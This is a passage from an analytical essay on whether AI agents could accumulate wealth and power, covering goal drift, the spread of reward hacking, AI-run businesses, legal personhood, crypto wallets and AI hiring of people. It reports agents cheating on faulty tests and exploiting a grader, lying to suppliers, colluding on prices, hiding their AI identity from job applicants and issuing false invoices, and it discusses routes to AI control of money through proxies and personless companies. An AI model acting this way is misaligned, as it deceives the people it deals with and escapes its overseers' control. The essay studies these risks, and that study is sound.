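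Models seem particularly weak at judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent trying to reshape a town's transport policy would constantly have to decide what to try next, with no automatic check on whether it had chosen well.

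Consistency depends on more than ability, because even a capable agent can lose track of its goal, which researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when their environment pressured them to change course, but the amount of drift varied widely between models. One cause seemed to be that agents increasingly copied patterns from their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew.

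The researchers also looked at agents that had to pursue one goal as a means to another, as any AI does when it gathers influence first and uses it later. An agent that spends years earning money to restore a river could go on earning money and never start the restoration. It would still accumulate influence, perhaps more than before.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines how the context an agent works in can cause it to drift from its goal, for instance when it takes over the records of an agent that has already drifted. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs. Luna's forgotten attendance policy was a milder version of the same problem.

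*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates mistakes that repeat from mistakes that scatter. If a model takes the same test many times, its error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is the tendency to make different ones. A model whose errors are mostly bias looks as if it is pursuing the wrong objective, while one whose errors are mostly variance is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident. The paper calls variance's share of the error "incoherence". Its title comes from the theory that more intelligent systems are less coherent, so that no single goal describes their behaviour well.

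If that theory is right, a very capable AI might be too erratic to carry out a long plan, but even with high incoherence on each decision, it could still have a steady effect over many. Suppose bias² makes up only 1% of an agent's error. The bias is then about a tenth the size of the noise, and by the formula used in the town example, the total bias matches the typical total noise after about 100 decisions. This requires the bias to point the same way every time. If a model reliably gets one question wrong in favour of cars and another in favour of buses, it is biased on both questions, but its errors don't consistently favour either form of transport.

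### What survives when the model changes?

Developers replace models every few months. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR added five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to its charts between August 2025 and April 2026. When METR (2026) updated its method in January, it retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer publicly available.

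If each new model had its own unrelated leanings, that would strongly protect against the slow accumulation of influence. Successive models would then resemble the agent whose aim changes at random every 100 days, and whose effect never grows as large as the noise.

A shop's written instructions, bank account and stored notes still remain when its owner switches to a newer model, so an aim the owner wrote down can easily outlast the model that first pursued it. Companies already keep their aims this way as their staff change. An aim that one model picked up by accident in training would have to reach the next model through the notes or appear again in its training. It could appear again if the developer trains both models in similar ways, so frequent replacement is weaker protection than it first seems.

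### Many copies leaning the same way

Copies of a model can act like a bloc even without trying to achieve anything together. In one test of the letter game with Llama 3.1, agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. By an agent's third round, after some matches and mismatches, M's share was 56.3%, and groups went on to settle on M more often than chance would explain. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this bias.

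Dishonest habits can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct answer could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass it and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Most of the 20,111 agents in the study were copies of one OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

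Other agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

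Google DeepMind saw a faster case in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved (Import AI, 2026).

These habits were widespread but weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Not every model picked up the habit, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

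A shared lean of this kind is different from an aim. Suppose the town council notices that its AI adviser always favours fewer cars and starts to ignore it. An agent with that aim might try to win over the shopkeepers instead, while a thousand copies that only leaned that way would keep giving the same advice. The copies could have a lot of influence before people started ignoring them, but nobody, including the copies, could use that influence for a new purpose, so it would not be power in the sense used here.

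A lean can also be easier to remove once somebody finds it. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated when working in teams with no earlier work to copy. An agent that wanted to cheat for some further reason would probably have depended less on that sentence.

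## Can AI earn more than people and firms do?

Financial gains are easier to keep than changes in people's opinions, but an AI that reinvested every dollar would not increase its share of the world's wealth if everyone else's wealth grew just as fast. To increase its share, it would have to out-earn people and firms for decades.

### How a share of wealth grows

Let s be a holder's share of all wealth, g the yearly growth of its wealth, and h the yearly growth of everyone else's. The holder's wealth divided by everyone else's is s/(1 − s), and each year this ratio grows by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + h). After t years it is

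s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = s(0)/(1 − s(0)) × ((1 + g)/(1 + h))^t

The holder owns half of everything when the ratio reaches 1. A holder that starts with 1% has a ratio of 1/99, so it needs

t = ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

years. With growth of 5% against 2%, that is about 159 years. With 20% against 5%, it is about 34. In the slower case everyone else is also about 23 times richer by the end.

These figures assume that the holder earns the same return at any size, which nobody does. An investor with $1 million can buy an underpriced share without moving its price much, but one investing $100 billion pushes the price up until the share is no longer underpriced. A chain of shops opens its first branches on the best streets and has to settle for worse locations as it grows. Large holders also attract imitators and competition regulators.

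How much this matters depends on how early the advantage starts to fade. Suppose the holder begins with 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grows at 20% while everyone else's grows at 5%.

| What happens to the growth advantage | Years to reach half |
|---|---|
| It never changes | 34 |
| It shrinks in proportion to the share that others still hold | 42 |
| It halves every time the holder's share doubles | About 510 |

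In the second row, the holder still has nearly all of its advantage when it owns a tenth of everything, so the decline adds only eight years. The holder in the third row has one very good business that can't absorb more money, so the extra income from it stays the same relative to the whole economy, however rich the holder becomes. We therefore can't infer much about who will end up owning most of the world's wealth from a very high return on a small sum, unless the holder can earn the same return on a large one.

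### Patience and good forecasts

Robert Becker's 1980 paper *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* models an economy in which households can save but cannot borrow against future earnings. If nothing interferes, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. As households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls, until it is just high enough to persuade the most patient household to keep what it has. At that return, everyone else would rather spend now, so they run their savings down to nothing.

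A more patient household can take a long time to catch up with a richer, less patient one through saving alone. Suppose two households live entirely off their savings and earn the same return. In a standard version of the model, a household that values next year's well-being at β times this year's spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year. If β is 0.98 for the first household and 0.96 for the second, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's grows by about 2.1% a year. If the first household started with 1% of their combined wealth, it would need about 223 years to reach half.

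Becker's model depends on the patience of whoever decides how much to spend. If an AI makes that decision, it might be more patient than any household, since it doesn't retire, raise children or want luxuries, though it does have to pay for computing. If its owner decides, the owner can take money out as dividends.

AI systems might also get richer by predicting better. The economists who study "market selection" ask whether accurate traders take the money of inaccurate ones until only the accurate ones matter. Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) proves that they do if everyone is equally patient and traders can bet on every possible event. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), combine patience and accuracy into one score for each trader:

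ln β − D

D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero for a perfect forecaster. A trader with a lower score than another trader ends up with almost none of the wealth.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob bet every year on a fair coin. Ann knows that it is fair, and her β is 0.96. Bob wrongly thinks that it lands heads 60% of the time, but his β is 0.98. Bob's error is

D = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

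so his score is −0.0406 and Ann's is −0.0408. Bob slowly takes over the market (very slowly, with scores this close), even though Ann is right about the coin and he is not.

The better forecaster can lose in other ways. Blume and Easley show that if traders can't bet on everything, a mistaken trader may survive, for instance because the mistake leads them to save more. Their 2006 theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If the economy keeps growing, attitudes to risk also affect who survives. *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), an earlier paper of theirs, considers traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth. In that case, an accurate trader who bets too timidly or too boldly can lose to a less accurate one who happens to bet in better proportions. For example, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time will still go broke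 if they stake everything on every toss.

These results are about betting against people who disagree with you. Most people and firms earn their income by making something customers will pay for, and AI agents have recently had many chances to try that.

### What AI agents have earned so far

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest test, in which Andon Labs, the startup behind Luna's shop, let three of the strongest public models launch five online businesses each on 30 November 2026. Every business had $1,000 in real money, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and the ability to create sub-agents. The models had to come up with their own business ideas, and the rules banned cold outreach.

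All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away willing customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $698, but lost an average of $203 per business because it advertised heavily. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Among the businesses the benchmark lists, Same Day Funeral Programs had both the highest revenue and the largest loss ($503).

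The ranking puts a model with no customers first, so it is a poor guide to who can earn money. Fable's results are more informative. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, while Faisal puts the usual rate for people at about 4%. If Fable had matched that rate at the same average price, and the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five businesses would have nearly broken even, losing about $70 in total instead of $1,013. That estimate leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

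Computing can cost more than everything else. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They spent about $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on computing, and earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of their time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices.

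Agents do much better when somebody else has already found the customer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations and architectural drawings. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was introduced, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

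This is very fast progress on real work with real prices. The index still leaves out finding clients, agreeing a fee and revising work after complaints, and its designers excluded projects that need a lot of back-and-forth with the client. It also measures the share of projects completed successfully, not the share of earnings. If clients paid $200 for every success and nothing for every failure, an agent would average $83 per project before computing costs. But an agent that fails three times in five would soon run out of clients, unless it could tell in advance which jobs to refuse or had a person check its work.

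### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can keep a business going for a simulated year. The model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers that try to cheat it. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

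GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 rankings with $15,515, which is 31 times what it started with. Its one machine can't absorb much more money, so this result belongs in the third row of the table, not the first, even though the return looks far better than any in the wealth calculation above.

People could probably still do better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. The best scores have risen fairly steadily, by $822 a month, and at that pace would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate. Yet Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026, when discussing a real vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." An office snack machine may leave less room for clever buying than the simulation does, but Petersson also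 has a product to sell, which may have influenced his remark.

More capable models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came only twelfth in a test that involved running a simulated vending machine for a year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper behind it. It then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may understate how well it would run a real machine, or the same suspicion might lose money there too.

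Some of the profits come from lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that those were the old prices. A real wholesaler who found out might refuse to deal with it again, or tell others, so lying probably pays better in a one-year simulation than in a trade where people know one another. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most.

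### An office shop and a trading contest

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual requests and resisted attempts to order dangerous goods. But it also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and repeatedly let staff talk it into discounts.

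A second phase of Anthropic and Andon Labs' AI-run shop went better. IntuitionLabs points out that the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra AI roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Another AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give its stock away. Office customers who are trying to break the shop are harder to deal with than ordinary ones, although anyone selling to the public will meet a few people like that.

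Four of six AI models lost money in a trading contest in autumn 2025, even though trading ought to suit AI better than work that needs a shop, staff or a body. The research company Nof1 ran the contest, called Alpha Arena, and gave each model $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and the six together lost more than a quarter of their money.

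The contest tells us very little about skill. Two weeks of borrowed-money bets on a few volatile coins mostly measures luck and appetite for risk, and these models are more than a year old. A proper test would take much longer. If a trader beats the market by α a year on average, and its yearly results vary around that average by σ, then its average lead is twice the standard error only after

T = (2σ/α)²

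years. With α at 5% and σ at 20%, that is 64 years. The calculation works like the one for the town with too many cars, and here it also protects bad traders from being found out. An AI that made thousands of small unrelated bets a year would have a much smaller σ and could prove itself sooner, but there are only so many such bets to find, and trading firms with fast computers already look for them.

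### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, Luna's shop, has the longest public record of any of these businesses. It opened in April 2026 on Union Street in Cow Hollow, where plenty of people walk past. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised for staff, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

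The early results were mixed. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported mistakes in the staff schedule and large orders of unneeded goods. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Thirteen days in, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, listed growing revenue, orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local art and a new book club. It also said that some customers came only out of curiosity about AI, and that novelty would not keep the shop going through a three-year lease.

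Customers don't seem to have come back in large numbers. The shop made no profit in the three months, and in August it dismissed the worker who had kept arriving late. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted a reporter from the news site SFGate who found no one else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. Customers buy from Luna over a telephone handset at the counter, and when the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. Screens on the wall showed that Luna's $100,000 budget had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was well below the cost of the AI.

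A loss of $40,000 in about five months is about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last until about spring 2027, two years before the lease ends. It could last longer, because some of the early spending was on setting up the shop.

A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that his job was almost like running the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a stray coaster and asked someone to pick it up. Even so, the clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

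It is unclear how much of the loss Luna caused. Many people have lost money on shops selling candles and board games, and nobody ran a similar shop nearby under a human manager for comparison. The workers also do much of the managing, so Luna is only partly responsible for what goes right. Sonnet 4.6 is also well behind the best models of December 2026. On the other hand, unlike an ordinary shop, this one benefits from free publicity and a parent company that cares more about the experiment than the money.

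In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. After two weeks it had received very favourable press coverage, including PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that the café had early sales of more than $5,700 but less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, after heavy spending on setup.

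Mona hired baristas, and the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but Mona was worse at buying supplies. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Willison notes, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Anyone who has made a sandwich would know that canned tomatoes are unsuitable. The staff began displaying Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI does better at simpler businesses, and the results fit this pattern: it did best with the vending machine, less well with the shop and worst with the café.

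### Why better work may not mean more wealth

Suppose these problems go away, and AI systems run most kinds of business better than people do. They could still fail to get rich.

Suppose a job costs a human firm $100, and an AI model can do it for $60. The first firm to use the model can charge $95, win every customer and keep $35 per job. But other firms can rent the same model. If one of them charges $90, the first has to match it, and the price keeps falling until it is just above $60. Customers then get most of the benefit. Some of the rest goes to whoever owns things that other firms can't easily copy, such as a well-placed building or a famous brand, and some goes to the model's developer if it has few rivals and can raise its fee.

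On Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 made a combined $34,200 when each ran a vending machine alone. When the three put their machines at the same location, they made $26,554, or 22% less. Part of the drop came from sharing the same customers, but Andon Labs also describes price wars.

Having the best model gives a firm an edge only until others catch up. GPT-6 Sol scores 93% of what GPT-6 Astra does for about an eighth of the computing cost, and Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models are about 111 days behind the best Western ones on this test. An edge that adds ten percentage points to annual growth adds about 3% to its holder's wealth over 111 days. The holder of the 1% share needed its edge for decades, so it would have to find a new one every few months, each time before its rivals.

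A longer-lasting advantage would have to come from something competitors can't quickly rent. A developer could run businesses with its strongest model instead of selling access to it. This is probably the clearest route, because the developer could use each model to help build the next one, but it would lose the access fees. A firm could have data that nobody else can collect, like the repair history of every lift in a country. It could buy land, power stations or mines while prices are low, then profit as other people's AI systems bid for them. Or it could run the marketplace where everyone trades, since buyers go where the sellers are.

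None of these advantages is unique to AI. Railways, oil companies and search engines all had some of them. But AI might make it possible to operate at a large scale with fewer coordination problems. A company of 100,000 people struggles to keep them all working toward the same ends, while 100,000 copies of one model could share what they learn within minutes. Vending-Bench doesn't test this kind of coordination, and the agent that lost track of several orders when Fortune's journalists flooded it with requests was a single agent, far from operating at that scale.

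In all these cases the profit goes to the owner of the business. An AI gains wealth of its own only if it can keep what it earns, and whether it can is a separate and mostly legal question.

### When agents trade with each other

The gains reach customers only if firms really compete. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) described a contest in which three models ran neighbouring machines and could email each other under false names. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that they were rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and also tried to set itself up as a wholesaler to the others. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered it about thirty times and rejected it every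 time. Whether customers benefit may therefore depend on how a developer trained a particular version of a model. If rival firms all rent the same version, they could end up with high prices without holding any meeting that a regulator could find.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers what happens when such dealings become a large part of the economy. The paper classifies these markets by whether people designed them or they grew up by themselves, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily money and trouble pass between them and the ordinary human economy. The researchers expect that, without deliberate planning, a very large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge.

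Small differences in skill could matter more in markets where AI agents bargain than they do in a shop. A person might haggle over a car once in five years, but an agent could bargain over electricity, delivery slots and insurance all day. If a better agent got its owner 1% more out of every deal than a worse one, someone who earns and spends $50,000 a year through such agents would be $500 a year better off, and a firm with a turnover of $5 billion would gain $50 million. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns of this kind of inequality, where people who can afford stronger agents get better terms from everyone else. One of its proposals is to give every user's agent the same amount of a special currency, so that agents start out equal when they bid for scarce resources.

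That would work only if people couldn't top up the currency with ordinary money, so the market would have to be less permeable. This would also limit what an AI could do with its winnings, which it could spend on computing time or priority in a queue, but not on a building or a person's wages. However, companies want agents that can buy real things, and Luna's company card already works in any shop.

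## Can an AI own money and pay people to act for it?

Luna can pay with its company card in any shop but can't carry the shopping home. Some people think AI systems will never have much influence because software has no hands, so it can't build a factory, guard a door or water a plant.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker can, and can pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to do the rest. It compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. People with legitimate power also act through others. An investor can own half the flats in a city without doing any of the repairs, and most of a prime minister's job is talking and signing papers.

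An AI doesn't need a body to get people to act for it, but it may lack the means that people have to enforce orders and agreements. Officials carry out a prime minister's orders because the law requires it, and tenants pay a property investor because a court would otherwise evict them. An imprisoned crime boss can't go to court, but people outside obey him because they are family or expect a beating if they don't. If a builder takes an AI's deposit and disappears, the AI can't sue in its own name and has no relatives to go after the builder.

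The AI would have to rely on persuasion and money. The same page mentions a language model that got hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, without even trying. Getting them to come back the next morning and unload a lorry would probably have taken wages. (*How could AI gain standing in social life and politics?* looks at people who help an AI for nothing.)

### Who owns what an AI earns

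A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes them as the property of the companies that create them.

An AI is legally property and can't own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to somebody else, usually the person or company that runs it. The revenue from Luna's shop belongs to Andon Labs, which is also the legal employer of the two workers. Luna could not have employed them because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an AI agent cannot enter an employment contract.

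An agent can still make deals on someone else's behalf. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) asks who the other party is when an agent hires a worker, and suggests it could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, gives part of the answer. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract between their users even if nobody looked at the terms. Someone whose agent orders 500 chairs can't get out of the deal merely because no human approved it.

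Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something its user never wanted. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. If the agents cheat a customer, a court may struggle to hold the founder responsible for acts the founder knew nothing about. According to JURIST, criminal guilt generally depends on what the defendant intended, knew or recklessly ignored. Some harm might therefore go unpunished, but the agents don't gain any money from it, since the profits still belong to the company.

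### Companies run by software

The company in that example is a legal person, so an AI that controlled it could use its money without owning any. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described an extreme case, the "personless corporation". As JURIST retells it, the company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its own shares. Outsiders would hardly notice the difference, and Dan-Cohen thought nothing in corporate law prevented such a company.

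Some current rules make this harder. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director to be human. A company also can't vote with shares it has bought back, so somebody else has to choose the directors. A human director who signs whatever the AI recommends would satisfy the Delaware rule, but could still refuse to sign, and shareholders could sue a director who never checked anything.

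Limited liability companies have looser rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could bind such a company to a program's decisions and then leave it with no human members, although other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Since 2021 Wyoming has also recognised companies that still have members but let them share management with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed transactions automatically.

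Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI itself. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to things like animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators may have been at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

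Officials have shown less interest in granting AI systems legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", partly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personhood.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares the "fictional" personhood of a company with the legal identity of a human being as statuses that AI might receive. An AI seeking ordinary influence would need only corporate personhood, because companies can already own land, hire staff and pay lobbyists. Even under a ban on AI personhood, it could get much of the same benefit by running a company for a cooperative owner.

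### Spending accounts and wallets

Banks have to check who their customers are, and an AI has no passport. But it can spend from somebody else's account or use a form of money that doesn't require proof of identity.

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse take the first approach and spend from accounts that a user connects. The user owns the money and can disconnect the agent. Such agents could still have a lot of influence together. If ten million people each let the same agent spend $500 a month, and it moved 1% of that from one set of shops to another, the favoured shops would gain $50 million a month. But this influence is much less flexible than having its own money, because the agent can only redirect purchases its users wanted to make anyway.

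An owner can also set tighter limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a document for every agent that lists what it may do, when it must refer a decision to someone else and how its owners can retire it. Software would check each action against the document and block any that it doesn't allow. The people responsible for the agent would sign the document. The agent could read it but would not be a party to it.

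With cryptocurrency, an AI can control money more directly. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that nobody can disable the wallet through the payment system's own rules. They imagine agents that earn enough to keep themselves running without a human sponsor. To do so, an agent's expected revenue must at least cover its costs:

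E[R] ≥ C

Here R is revenue over some period, and C includes the costs of running the model, renting computers, paying for tools and transactions, and redoing failed work. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility, but acknowledge there is little evidence of any agent supporting itself for long. They also cite agents' poor results on freelance projects as a reason for doubt, but this is out of date after this year's progress on the Remote Labor Index. However, every business in Andon Labs' November test lost money even before computing costs.

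An agent that has the key to a wallet also does not necessarily own the money in it. A court would probably treat the coins as belonging to whoever runs the agent. The agent could not sue a thief, and it would face identity checks again when it tried to exchange coins for ordinary money to pay rent or wages. Qu and colleagues expect developers, who want the profits, to prefer sharing the agent's wallet or taking part of its surplus. A developer who shares the wallet can stop the agent by withdrawing the funds.

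If an AI persuades a human proxy to hold its money in a bank account, the proxy could simply keep the money. Suppose the proxy earns a yearly fee of 2% of the fund and discounts future money by 5% a year. If the fund never grows, all the future fees together are worth 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40% of the fund, so a selfish proxy would do better to take the whole fund. If the fund grows by 4% a year, the future fees are worth 0.02 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04), or twice the fund, and a selfish proxy would do better to stay. An AI that keeps making money can therefore hold on to a proxy when a struggling AI can't, though one bad year might be enough to change the proxy's mind.

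### What happened when agents tried to hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, was built for AI agents to hire people. An agent can search for people by location and hourly rate, then message one or post a task, which the site calls a bounty (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photo.

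The number of people willing to work has always been far larger than the amount of work.

| 2026 | People signed up | Work on offer | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 539,000 | 303 listings with places for 12,049 workers | 295 places filled |
| March | 590,000 | 11,300 bounties | 5,500 jobs, according to a co-founder |
| May | No figure | 779 task listings | No figure, but requesters had cancelled 404 of the listings |
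| July | 776,000 | No figure | No figure |
| December | 787,000 | No figure | No figure |

The February count of jobs comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, who downloaded every public listing they could find. The site was advertising 12,049 bounties at the time, but that number matched the total of worker places across only 303 listings, some of which offered hundreds of places for the same small task on social media. The March figure may also count places rather than listings. The count of completed listings was unreliable too, since 35 of the 37 marked as completed had no place filled.

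On the March figures, there were about 107 sign-ups for every completed job. Growth in sign-ups has also nearly stopped, with only about 11,000 more between July and December.

Most of the employers seem to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May and found that 676 were labelled "human" and 72 "agent" or "bot". Nobody had verified these labels. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had found that a third of listings arrived through channels meant for software, while the site labelled nearly all of them "human". A person can use those channels too, so the true share of AI employers is unknown. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in an interview for *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings themselves.

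Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied for a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. Then an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He made no money in two days, and Becher reports that Rogers found human founders micromanaging supposedly independent bots to promote their companies. One of the two researchers behind the February count followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and was also never paid.

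People do complete some of the jobs. In October, someone in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but Pérez Colomé found that a Hungarian artist had posted the listing. Another person earned €9 for walking in circles for ten minutes in front of Porto City Hall, and the listing gave no reason.

RentAHuman is starting to look like an ordinary site for casual work. In December, its *Hire humans for any task* suggested hiring people to put a sign on a busy corner, test a product or find out which of several designs people prefer. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the startup investor that backs the company, lists a staff of three. It says the company collects data for AI and robotics firms and is experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman's competitors have done worse. YeckehZaare found a total of one listing on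 two rival sites, and four when checking again in August.

This is weak evidence that agents can't use human workers, because few agents have had both a budget and a reason to hire anyone. It is better evidence that many people would work for an agent. The 303 listings in February drew 50,953 applications from people who couldn't reliably tell whether a human or an AI would employ them.

### What payment buys

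Paying strangers works best when a job is short and the result is easy to check. Suppose a job pays w, doing it properly costs the worker c in time and effort, and the employer catches a faked result with probability q. A worker who gets caught loses the pay, any future work worth V, and any further penalty F, such as damages in a lawsuit. The honest choice pays better when

q × (w + V + F) > c

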